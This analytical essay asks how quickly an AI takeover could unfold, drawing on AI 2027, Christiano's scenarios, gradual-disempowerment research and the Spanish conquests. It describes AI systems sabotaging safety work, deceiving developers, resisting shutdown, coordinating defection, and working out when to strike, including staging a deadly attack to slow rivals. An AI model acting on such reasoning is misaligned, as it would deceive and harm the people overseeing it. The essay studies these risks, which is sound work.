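Kulveit and colleagues give no timescale of their own. They call the mechanism they describe "gradual" because it needs no sudden jump in ability or planned seizure of power. But they quote a forecast from Andrew Critch, who also wrote the "flash economy" scenario. In 2024 he gave a 50 percent chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of that risk, 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. The gradual process he forecasts could therefore finish within the working life of someone who is now 30.

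Christiano gives no dates either. He says he would be worried even if people had several years, and that a fast enough takeoff would make his story less likely because companies wouldn't have time to deploy AI widely first. Clarke recalls him saying that the future might resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years, the equivalent change would take from about ten months to eight years. Most people would consider a ten-month takeover quick, even without an attack.

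The loss may also be uneven. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, automation proceeds steadily until no human tasks are left. Wages rise for much of that time, because AI makes the remaining human work more productive, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Workers would keep most of their bargaining power for years, then lose it in a small fraction of the total time. Anyone who judged the danger by wages would see the least reason to act during the years when acting was easiest. How long a slow takeover would take therefore depends heavily on how quickly firms and governments adopt AI, which the argument about incentives doesn't establish.

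### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She argues that smaller harms could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold and cause an existential catastrophe, which kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Researchers often assume that such a catastrophe must come from one decisive event. People usually treat the smaller harms as ethical or social problems and leave them out of discussions of catastrophe.

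Her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, weaker digital and biological security, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each makes the others harder to deal with. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down the banks for a week. A society would probably recover if its officials were trusted and its public finances were healthy. It might not if years of smaller damage had already put many people out of work and destroyed trust in official announcements, and other systems were under attack at the same time.

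Kasirzadeh's scenario is slow only until the triggering event, after which society collapses quickly and permanently. A collapse also isn't necessarily an AI takeover, since a ruined country may have no AI system in charge. Her account is relevant to takeover mainly because of its point of no return. If some shock is bound to come, a society could lose its chance to recover long before the shock arrives, and that society would be much easier for a hostile AI system to defeat.

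### The East India Company comparison

Some writers compare technology firms with the East India Company, which began as a trading business and ended up governing much of India. The political scientist Allison Stanger does so in her essay "The AI Raj". According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she believes technology firms, and AI companies in particular, are repeating colonisation at higher speed. She compares this to the rapid entry into American public life of DOGE, the cost-cutting office the Trump administration set up in 2025. She expects the firms to gain power by controlling information, critical infrastructure and cryptocurrency that escapes public oversight. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* applies her warning to India, where foreign firms that dominated all three might hollow out the country's sovereignty from within.

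Stanger's colonisers, the "unelected digital sovereigns", are companies and the people who own and run them, so the future she fears is not an AI takeover, even if AI is their main tool. Her comparison gives the slow case more limited support, because it shows how a private body can take over the work of a state by first making itself useful. If governments came to depend on a few firms, and those firms handed their own decisions to AI systems, AI could acquire powers of government without dealing with a government directly.

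The comparison also gives some reason for hope, because people may still have the means to respond. William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the Company, recently gave a similar warning about large technology firms. According to Common Dreams, he thinks the legal tools for breaking up such power still exist but governments lack the nerve to use them. A court can summon a company's directors and a state can seize its shares, but neither option would exist if control had spread across millions of AI systems in every ministry and firm.

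### Aristocrats who lost their power

A critic might accept all of this and ask why it would be bad. European aristocrats lost most of their political power over the last two centuries, and many of their descendants live longer and more comfortably than dukes did in 1800. People could likewise lose their influence to AI systems and end up far richer and healthier.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, supports the critic by distinguishing the power to do things from the power to control other people. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more with it, but the cured patients can do more too. AI systems could likewise gain far more power to do things without taking anything from humans. People might lose their say over the direction of civilisation and still be able to find food, friends and meaningful work. Bales also notes that trade is often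 safer than force and takes fewer resources, and that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards the future it wanted. This is a value judgement, and someone who cares mostly about living standards may not share it.

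The better reply is that the aristocrats lost power to people with the same needs. Factory owners and voters also wanted food, clean water, hospitals and protection from violence, so the societies they built provided these to former dukes as well. An economy run by and for machines would need energy, land and raw materials, and might use them more profitably than people could. Necessities could then become too expensive for people, even while total output grew. Māori in New Zealand were also better off for a time, but they could not protect their gains once the British wanted something else.

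Wealth may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position, owning the most valuable assets of the time, and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who hope to live on their shares in AI companies would be in a similar situation, and would also need AI-run courts and police to keep enforcing their claims.

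Whether people could recover matters as much as how well they live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective), and rates the chance that a loss is permanent separately. A former aristocrat might have fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, but could still vote, start a business or stand for parliament. A population that had fallen to 0.3 and couldn't recover would be in much greater danger, even if it was richer, because everything it had would depend on AI systems continuing to provide it. The critic is right that losing relative power doesn't automatically make people worse off, but it does leave them unable to do much if things get worse.

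### What if people fight back?

The sociological objection is that people would resist a takeover that took so long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. For example, firms gain power by replacing workers, then use that power to replace more. In real societies, harm also produces opposition, and enough opposition can slow or reverse a change.

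Jedlička gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and of the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and a strike by Hollywood writers in 2023. AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Jedlička imagines a political conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He also expects different countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. He thinks fear of an AI breakthrough could cause a political upheaval before any breakthrough happens, which he calls a "social singularity".

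The slow case has a serious gap in its treatment of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues discuss it only briefly, mainly to say that AI surveillance and automated weapons could prevent it. That may be true at a late stage, when the government already has those tools, but it has little bearing on the earlier years, when workers, soldiers and voters can still cause a great deal of trouble. Kulveit and colleagues do believe that people can still intervene, and they propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI can own, and taxes on AI revenue.

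Their best reply is that resistance works when the powerful depend on the people resisting, and AI removes that dependence. The Hollywood writers could win protections because the studios needed their scripts, but a strike by people whom nobody employs doesn't stop anything. The Luddites had much less success, because the British government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Opposition may also have to succeed in several large countries at about the same time, since a country that gave up AI on its own could fall behind its rivals.

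If this reply is right, timing is crucial, because people have the most power to resist while they still do most of the work, when they have suffered the least harm. If they organise early, they may secure laws and agreements that stop the process. By the time most of them have lost their jobs, they will have far less power to do so, even though they will have more reason to try. Jedlička's point about anticipation matters here, since people can act on the harm they expect before it arrives.

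Organised resistance could also make a slow takeover end abruptly. Jedlička allows that events might unfold as the gradual accounts describe for years or decades, until unrest or revolution breaks out with little warning. A revolt could restore human control, but if it failed, a frightened government could use it as an excuse to replace its remaining human soldiers and police with machines in a few months, a change that might otherwise have taken twenty years.

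## The case for a slow build-up and a quick seizure

AI systems might spend years becoming useful before any of them turned on people. Companies would use them to manage money and run power grids, and governments would use them to write advice and eventually to operate weapons. Throughout this period, the systems would do roughly what their owners wanted. Then, when people could no longer run an economy or fight a war without them, many of the systems would stop obeying within days or weeks.

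This position combines the slow case's gradual build-up with the quick case's assumption that some AI systems have aims of their own and hide them. It doesn't require one laboratory to get far ahead of the world. It also doesn't have to explain how a system in a laboratory would gain control of an army, because the systems already run the army by the time they seize power. People who lose influence gradually might organise and take it back, but the systems they depend on could act against them first.

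### From useful service to sudden failure

The best-known version of this argument is the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which he called "going out with a bang". Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because high scores get it deployed. Christiano was unsure how often training would produce such systems. He thought it very plausible that this would happen by default, and possible but less likely that it would happen almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

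At first these systems gain influence by helping people and looking harmless. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a policing system starts seizing resources to defend itself when officials want to shut it down. People understand the danger in general terms, but relying less on AI would be expensive, and they may not agree to do it without a clear warning shot. Christiano warned that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

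Eventually society would reach a point where it could not recover if much of its automation failed at once. A system that had benefited from behaving well would then benefit more from securing its position after a collapse. The collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, which would worsen the crisis and push other systems into conditions unlike any in their training. Frightened people would make mistakes too. Afterward, people would share the world with influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

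In this story, the point of no return comes before the sudden failure itself, when society first becomes unable to recover from one.

Christiano also described a version without any obvious catastrophe. Military leaders give an order one day and nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions and fails too. A commenter on the essay worried that such passages would lead readers to imagine a takeover without armies. The commenter argued that every effective army would be robotic by then, so people would face a military force they could not beat even if they united against it.

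### Why many systems would turn at once

One badly behaved system would not be a great problem in a world full of AI, because the others would help people stop it. The argument therefore needs a reason for many systems to rebel together. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) compared the situation to a coup. The systems all behave while they expect each other to side with humans, because rebelling would fail, but joining in becomes the better move if they all expect the rest to rebel. Both states are stable, and the systems can have the same aims in each.

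Suppose 1,000 AI systems run a country's infrastructure, and a takeover needs 400 of them. Fifty are ready to rebel if they think it would work, but they keep quiet because the other 950 would help to crush them. Then a war cuts communications and keeps human supervisors busy, so for a few weeks a takeover needs only 40 systems. The fifty can now win, and once they start winning, others have reason to join. An inspector who watched all 1,000 systems for ten years before the war would have seen only good behaviour.

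Christiano expected this arrangement to become less stable as AI took over more work, since a smaller group of defectors could then tip the balance. He also thought that even his optimistic futures would reach a point when AI systems acting together could overpower people. In those futures, people delay that point until they have good reason to think the systems wouldn't try.

Asked whether a takeover might happen in one country first and warn the rest, he thought a local disaster could be excellent evidence, but he worried about how developers would respond. If they only train the next systems not to do that particular thing, the systems may learn to avoid rebellions that are small enough for people to reverse. He called his conclusions speculative and put the chance of such outcomes at tens of percent, not very likely. He also expected that if the problem was real, laboratory experiments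 would probably show it clearly in advance, which would give people a better chance than the scenario alone suggests.

### How long the build-up might last

Even the build-up may be fast. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson forecast a continuous but fast takeoff, with no single model suddenly far ahead, in which people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. The critical period might last only three or four years. A struggle between people and several factions of AI might resemble colonial history, but it would have to happen within those few years rather than over centuries.

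Early in the build-up, people could do enough damage to the AI systems around them that the systems would have reason to bargain rather than fight. Each year, people would be able to threaten less damage. Medieval lords expected serfs to work as long as the lords could crush a revolt, without counting on their loyalty. A government might knowingly rely on untrustworthy AI in the same way, but the plan would fail when the balance of strength changed.

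People also wouldn't necessarily stop when they saw it changing. In North America, a leader losing a war against a neighbour might offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and the neighbour would then turn to the French to keep up. Both could see that this gave the Europeans more power, but neither could stop alone without risking defeat by the other. The United States and China could use AI against each other in much the same way.

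Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that if people tried to reverse the handover later, almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them machines, would oppose the attempt.

AI systems with odd goals might still find it convenient to keep markets, courts and property rights, and leave humans as a poor but protected minority. Kokotajlo has put the chance of such an outcome at only about 5 percent.

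### The race ending of AI 2027

The most detailed story of this kind is the "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published in 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. Its AI can replace the best human programmers by March 2027 and the best human AI researchers by August. In September the company has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, with little regard for human preferences.

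Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next system, Agent-5, if it keeps looking trustworthy. It intends to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. An older model, Agent-3, then notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. Each sign has an innocent explanation, and the probes are known to give false alarms.

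A memo about the evidence leaks to the press in October, and the public is furious. A joint committee of company and government representatives hears the case for shutting Agent-4 down. But a Chinese company is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which goes on to advise top officials. *AI 2027 is a scenario not a prediction* describes how Agent-5 manipulates the political system and arranges a sham peace treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and how robots come to run the economy. People's trust grows with every week that passes without treachery. In the last chapter of *AI 2027*, the AI in charge releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030. They spread silently until the AI triggers them, and most people die within hours.

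| When | What happens | Place on the three dates |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Tests and probes suggest that Agent-4 is working against its makers | First usable evidence, for company staff |
| October 2027 | The memo leaks and the committee votes to continue | First usable evidence for the public, and the earliest plausible point of no return |
| From November 2027 | Agent-5 replaces Agent-4 and gains the trust of officials | Latest plausible point of no return, at some stage in this process |
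| Mid-2030 | The biological attack | Visible loss of control |

People therefore have one or two months to respond if the vote was their last real chance. They have longer if the President could still have cut the power to OpenBrain's data centres the following winter, and officials in the scenario do agree in August on an emergency shutdown system. Either way, people lose control more than two years before they can see that they have. The seizure takes only hours, but by then people have already lost control, while the economy was booming.

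In this story, people with the authority to act on the evidence receive it in time, but they decide not to act because it is ambiguous and a rival is close behind. A wider lead over that rival could have helped them as much as better probes.

The ending is an obvious weakness. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) points out that the scenario gives the attacker technology far beyond today's but leaves the defenders much as they are now. If people also had very advanced tools against disease, a biological attack would be far from certain to work. This is a good objection to a scenario with a single rogue system, but it is weaker against the race ending as written, because the defenders' best tools there are AI systems, and the attacker controls or advises nearly all of them.

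### How the pace of AI 2027 has held up

The dates in *AI 2027* were not a consensus forecast, even among its writers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that they had accepted a less probable story in order to tell a detailed one.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged in mid-2026 that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, a company would reach the point in mid-2027 where it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and at 60 percent it would reach that point in early 2028. The group also revised its model of AI progress to account for the time developers must spend training a new system before they benefit from better methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

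A slower pace doesn't add much to the response window by itself. If everything ran at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, a two-month window would still be less than three months. The scenario's mistaken political predictions may matter more. It had China merging its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, but AI Futures Project found no sign of this and estimated that China was about seven months behind the United States. The scenario starts with a similar lag, around six months, which shrinks only after China steals an American model. Without the theft, the committee would have had a much weaker excuse for its vote.

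### When would an AI strike?

Suppose an AI system has aims that people would oppose, and isn't yet strong enough to be sure of beating them. Waiting makes it stronger but also adds rivals, because companies release more such systems every year. In a simple model, let P(t) be the system's chance of beating humanity if it strikes in year t, and let N(t) be the number of AI systems, including itself, that would then fight for control. If each is equally likely to win that fight, the system's chance of final success is P(t)/N(t).

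The table shows two cases. In both, the AI starts with no rivals and a 1 percent chance of beating humanity. In the first, P doubles every year while N grows by half. In the second, P grows by half every year while N doubles.

| Year | P doubles, N grows by half | Final success | P grows by half, N doubles | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% ÷ 1 | 1.0% | 1% ÷ 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% ÷ 2.3 | 1.8% | 2.3% ÷ 4 | 0.56% |
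| 4 | 16% ÷ 5.1 | 3.2% | 5.1% ÷ 16 | 0.32% |
| 6 | 64% ÷ 11.4 | 5.6% | 11.4% ÷ 64 | 0.18% |
| 8 | 100% ÷ 25.6 | 3.9% | 25.6% ÷ 256 | 0.10% |

In the first case the system should wait about six years and eight months, until P reaches 100 percent and its prospects peak at 6.8 percent. After that, delay only adds rivals, so it should strike at once. People would see years of peace and then a sudden attack that was certain to succeed.

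In the second case, the system's prospects are best on the first day, so it should attack immediately, even though it will fail 99 times in 100. In both cases, waiting helps only while P grows by a larger proportion each year than N does. The starting odds don't affect the second result, so a system with one chance in 100,000 should still attack immediately. This makes weak, slow-improving systems the most likely to rebel early. A world with many of them would see a stream of failed attacks, which would give people plenty of warning.

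In the model, a system can also do better with a hasty plan than with a reliable one. Suppose that, in the first case, the system finds a plan that is ready in three years but can never have more than a 50 percent chance of beating humanity. There would be about 3.4 contenders by then, so its chance of final success would be nearly 15 percent, more than twice what it could get from the plan that was sure to beat humanity.

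A system in the second case could improve its chances by slowing the arrival of rivals. Suppose that in year 3 it gives up half its strength to cut the growth in their number from 100 percent a year to 20 percent. By year 13 its chance of success reaches about 2 percent, double what an immediate attack offered. If it can't do this until year 6, its chance from then on never exceeds 0.4 percent, and it would have done better to attack on the first day. The system could slow rivals by making people afraid of AI. For example, it might arrange for a competitor to carry out an attack that kills a few hundred people. Governments might sensibly respond by banning all AI except what seems safe, which could leave the system that arranged the attack without rivals.

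### Cortés and the immortal machine

Cortés faced a similar choice between attacking early and waiting. Spanish power in the Americas was growing, and a later, larger expedition would have had a better chance against the Aztecs. But someone else might have led it, and Cortés wanted to be the conqueror himself. He went early and made up for his weakness with local allies. With slightly different luck, the Aztecs could have beaten him. If fear of rivals also pushes AI systems to act early, the first one to try may move before it is ready and need human collaborators, and people may well defeat it.

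This is only partly comforting, because the Aztecs would still have had to face the next expedition. Defeating Cortés would have helped them in the long run only if they had used the extra time to prepare.

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy expects an AI to be much more patient. Cortés had one lifetime to become rich and famous, but an AI system doesn't age. It could work its way into energy, finance, health care and government over decades, until people depended on it so heavily that they would barely resist. His argument holds up if we count only the time lost by waiting. A system that wants to use the resources of space for a billion years would lose 0.000005 percent of that time by waiting fifty years, so it should accept the delay for even a tiny improvement in its odds of success.

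But a system that doesn't age can still have a short life, because companies replace their models. In the first case in the table, waiting improves the odds by a third every year. That gain disappears if the developers also have a 25 percent chance each year of retiring the system or retraining away its goals. At 30 percent, the system should attack at once. Decades of patience therefore make sense only for a system that has protected itself from its makers or can make its successors share its goals. Agent-4 spends its time on that problem. Research on whether a model can secretly shape the next one may therefore be better evidence of how long an AI would wait than any argument about immortality.

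### What if the rivals don't want everything?

The model's most doubtful assumption is that every system wants the whole world and only one can have it. Ten evenly matched systems could fight, each with a one in ten chance of winning everything, or they could divide the world and take a tenth each. A system that values resources in proportion to their quantity would find these options equally good if fighting destroyed nothing. Since war is destructive, it should prefer the division, and a system with modest aims should prefer it much more strongly. In the other, happier ending of AI 2027, a weaker Chinese AI makes a bargain of this kind, cooperating in return for resources in deep space.

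Bargains need enforcement, though. Suppose two systems are sure to beat humanity if they both wait, and each then has a 50 percent chance of winning the fight between them. If one strikes early while the other waits, its chance of winning is 51 percent and its partner's is 10. If both strike early, each has a 20 percent chance. Each system does better by striking whatever its partner does, so both strike and end up with 20 percent instead of 50. But striking while the partner waits gains only one percentage point. Even a 5 percent risk of being punished with defeat would cut the traitor's chance from 51 to about 48 percent, which would make waiting together stable. The systems would then be in the position that Christiano described, with two stable outcomes, and the result would depend on what each expects the other to do.

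There may also be far fewer contenders than AI systems. Copies of one company's AI might share their deepest values, and perhaps only three to ten companies will be able to train the largest systems. If the number of contenders stayed at five, a system would have no reason to hurry and could wait until it was sure of beating humanity. The model's most reassuring result, that there would be many early attacks that were bound to fail, depends on there being many rivals with different goals.

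People can use the rivalry too, because if one system comes close to winning everything, the others have reason to help humans stop it. A government or company could also offer an amnesty that gives a system some of what it wants, such as its own data centre, if it admits to having the wrong goals. A system with a 1 percent chance of conquest and limited ambitions should take the offer. Kokotajlo's main worry about an amnesty is that people might break the promise, and that systems would expect them to.

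### How researchers divided in 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among possible causes. Three of the options resemble the three positions on speed: a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the slow and the sudden scenarios from Christiano's essay.

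Survey respondents gave every named scenario, including war and deliberate misuse, a median probability between 10 and 12.5 percent, and gave "other scenarios" 20 percent. They disagreed strongly, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Most were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The clearest shift in opinion was away from the quick case, since 69 percent said they had lowered their estimate for the single dominant system since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt a fast takeoff, or only to think that some other disaster would happen first.

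The survey is a rough guide to opinion about speed because its options overlapped and differed in the systems' motives as well as in pace. Researchers also answered it before chatbots became widely used. It still shows that specialists who took the danger seriously did not agree on how it would unfold.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not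 a representative sample of the field, but evidence can help answer the questions that divide them.

### Where the three positions part

People who expect a quick, slow or mixed takeover disagree about what past conquests show. A handful of Spaniards brought down an empire in two years, which seems to support the quick case. But if they won only because of allies, footholds and knowledge that took decades to gather, their conquest supports the mixed case. If the fall of the capital decided much less than the settlement that followed, it supports the slow case.

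They also disagree about how fast AI capability will grow. The mixed case depends on progress being slow enough for companies and armies to adopt AI before any system can take over without them. If progress is faster, Christiano expected much the same failure inside a laboratory.

How quickly capability becomes power is a separate dispute. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that sceptics expect limits on computing power to slow AI research, and factory construction and regulation to slow AI's effect on the economy. Someone who expects only the economic delays should expect a very capable system that has to wait for power, and would want to know what it does in the meantime.

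The remaining dispute is whether people would notice in time. In a quick takeover, a system hides until it can win, and in a slow one, the official figures look good throughout. A long build-up with many systems offers the most chances to catch one misbehaving. But people would have to treat a small failure as evidence about the systems that hadn't yet failed, while they could still manage without those systems.

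## How fast the Spanish and Portuguese conquests were

In the early sixteenth century, Spain and Portugal captured the capitals of the two largest empires in the Americas and several of the richest ports on the Indian Ocean. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital a little over two years after he landed. Francisco Pizarro took the Inca capital within about a year of capturing the Inca emperor. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized the Indian Ocean ports in less than a decade. All three began with tiny forces compared with their opponents', so their campaigns are the standard historical evidence for a quick AI takeover.

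### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Cortés reached the coast of Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He was acting against the orders of the governor of Cuba. He destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't leave, then set out for Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people at the centre of an empire of several million. On the way he fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and they then joined him.

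The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the city in November. By their own account, they took him hostage in his palace and gave orders through him for several months. The governor of Cuba then sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched back to the coast, defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. After Cortés returned, the rebels besieged him too. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out, losing roughly 800 to 1,200 men and several thousand Tlaxcalans.

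The Aztecs had thrown the invaders out after more than a year in which the conquest had seemed to be succeeding. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, and smallpox spread through central Mexico over the following months. When Cortés began the final siege of Tenochtitlan in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 native warriors. A shipbuilder in his company had also built 13 small warships for the lake around the city. The defenders could still win battles, and on 30 June they captured dozens of Spaniards and killed or captured about 2,000 of Cortés's native allies. The city fell on 13 August 1521, about 28 months after the landing.

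### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas*, an introduction to an interview with the writer Kim MacQuarrie, gives the number as 167 and the empire's population as 10 million. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the previous emperor and his heir a few years earlier, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca because the Spaniards promised they came in peace. Instead, they ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. His army was nearby but held back, probably out of confusion and fear for his life.

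For months Pizarro used Atahualpa to give orders to the Incas. Then he killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals, and took the capital, Cuzco, in late 1533. The Spaniards ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and he retreated to Vilcabamba, in the mountains. The Spaniards then fought a civil war. Manco's successors held out in Vilcabamba until 1572, so the Spaniards took about forty years to capture the last Inca stronghold, compared with about one year to capture the capital.

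### The Indian Ocean, 1506 to 1515

In 1506 Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan how to control the richest trade in the world. They would seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there without Portuguese consent. Portuguese ships had first reached India only eight years before, and Portugal had about one and a half million people.

Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He was often outnumbered, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, and he gained lasting control of Hormuz only in 1515, so accounts that call the plan complete by 1513 slightly overstate his success.

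In Asia, the Portuguese conquered harbours, and the empires behind them survived. *Portuguese Diplomacy in Asia in the Sixteenth Century* (2011) quotes a writer of the early 1600s who said that the king of Portugal had no more than "twenty leagues of land in all Asia". The Portuguese were strongest at sea. *Reassessing Portuguese Military Superiority in Asia in the Sixteenth Century* (De Jesus, 2021) notes that most studies infer general military superiority from naval gunnery and neglect the fighting on land.

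### Why Kokotajlo thinks these cases matter

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the three campaigns to argue that an AI might not need more power than everyone else combined before it could take over. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, knew very little about the empire he was invading, and had to fight other Spaniards on the way. Kokotajlo has called one version of the common opposing view "the China argument". It holds that because China is vastly more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, an AI would need to be vastly more capable than the best human.

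Kokotajlo thought better technology was part of the explanation, but he didn't think the lead was large. Steel armour and horses were new to the Aztecs, but armoured men could still be killed, and gunpowder was scarce. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did.

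He thinks the remaining factor was the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent about a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had never dealt with anyone like them. Atahualpa, for example, didn't think Pizarro would dare to kidnap him.

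An AI with a similar edge might therefore not need miraculous weapons. Kokotajlo suggested that better software for drones, missile defence, intelligence work and propaganda might be enough. He also thought that the fight might be between two groups of people, one of which took advice from AI. If that group won, its AI advisers might become the real rulers and use the people who obeyed them to subdue everyone else.

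Kokotajlo's claim that the technical lead was modest is doubtful for the Americas. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had iron weapons or horses, both of which the Romans had used fifteen centuries earlier. A Roman legion in Mexico might have had many of the same advantages as the Spanish. Kokotajlo later pointed out that many of Cortés's men gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. This supports his claim as far as armour is concerned, but he came to rank horses as more important. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese and their opponents had much more similar technology, and the Portuguese gained much less territory.

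### How each victory brings followers

A few months after the essay, Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* described military takeover as a kind of diplomacy. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey him, partly by winning battles and partly by becoming the leader they expect others to follow, since nobody wants to back the losing side. He can start with a small opponent, add the people he has defeated or impressed to his army, and use them against a bigger opponent. Some rivals join without a fight.

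If Cortés had 500 men in April 1519 and about 100,000 in May 1521, his army grew 200-fold in 25 months, doubling about every three months. More than 98 percent of the final army was native.

If each victory doubles a conqueror's army, he needs about eight victories to go from 500 men to 100,000, and only about eleven to reach a million. With a 90 percent chance of winning each fight, he has a 43 percent chance of winning eight in a row and a 31 percent chance of winning eleven. With a 70 percent chance in each fight, those figures fall to 6 and 2 percent. His chance of winning each fight therefore matters much more than the size of the empire, so comparing the two sides' total strength at the start predicts the result poorly.

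Cortés lost most of his Spaniards in the summer of 1520 and survived because the Tlaxcalans remained his allies. Defenders can stop a conqueror most easily at the beginning, when one defeat may end his campaign. The Aztecs had their best chances to stop Cortés when he was marching inland and when he was inside their city.

One reader asked why nobody has ever ruled the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. One reply was that as an empire grows, communication gets harder, and its people become less united as the outsiders they face get weaker and farther away. Another reader found that the largest premodern empires usually stopped growing at about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, and their empire split within a generation. AI systems could exchange messages across the world in a second, so distance would hinder them less. They would still have to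 keep their human followers loyal, at least until they no longer needed human help.

### Did disease do the work?

The 2020 essay mentioned smallpox only briefly, and Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, objected that it had left out the main cause. Native Americans had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases, which by some estimates eventually killed 90 to 95 percent of them. In Barnett's account, smallpox wrecked the Aztec chain of command before the final siege, and in Peru it caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Africans did have immunity to these diseases, and Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. He concluded that the conquests show the danger of pandemics, which an AI might engineer, but are weak evidence of what a small group can do with a slight military advantage.

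Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had succeeded without help from disease. He also argued that disease would not explain the other two cases even if it had removed 90 percent of each empire's strength. A force facing an empire 10,000 times its size would still have had to beat an opponent 1,000 times as strong.

Barnett thought this badly underestimated what an epidemic does. Survivors may be blind, hungry or busy nursing relatives, and nobody may know who is in command. Another reader suggested Barnett was describing a loss of 99.9 percent of a society's power. In that case, odds of 10,000 to 1 would shrink to 10 to 1, and a victory by well-equipped veterans would be much less surprising.

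Kokotajlo at first partly conceded, adding that small forces could do this at least in times of chaos and disruption. He then wrote down predictions, with probabilities, before reading William Prescott's long histories of both conquests, published in the 1840s.

| Prediction | Confidence | Kokotajlo's verdict after reading |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers of Cortés's allies and enemies killed by disease were within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes |
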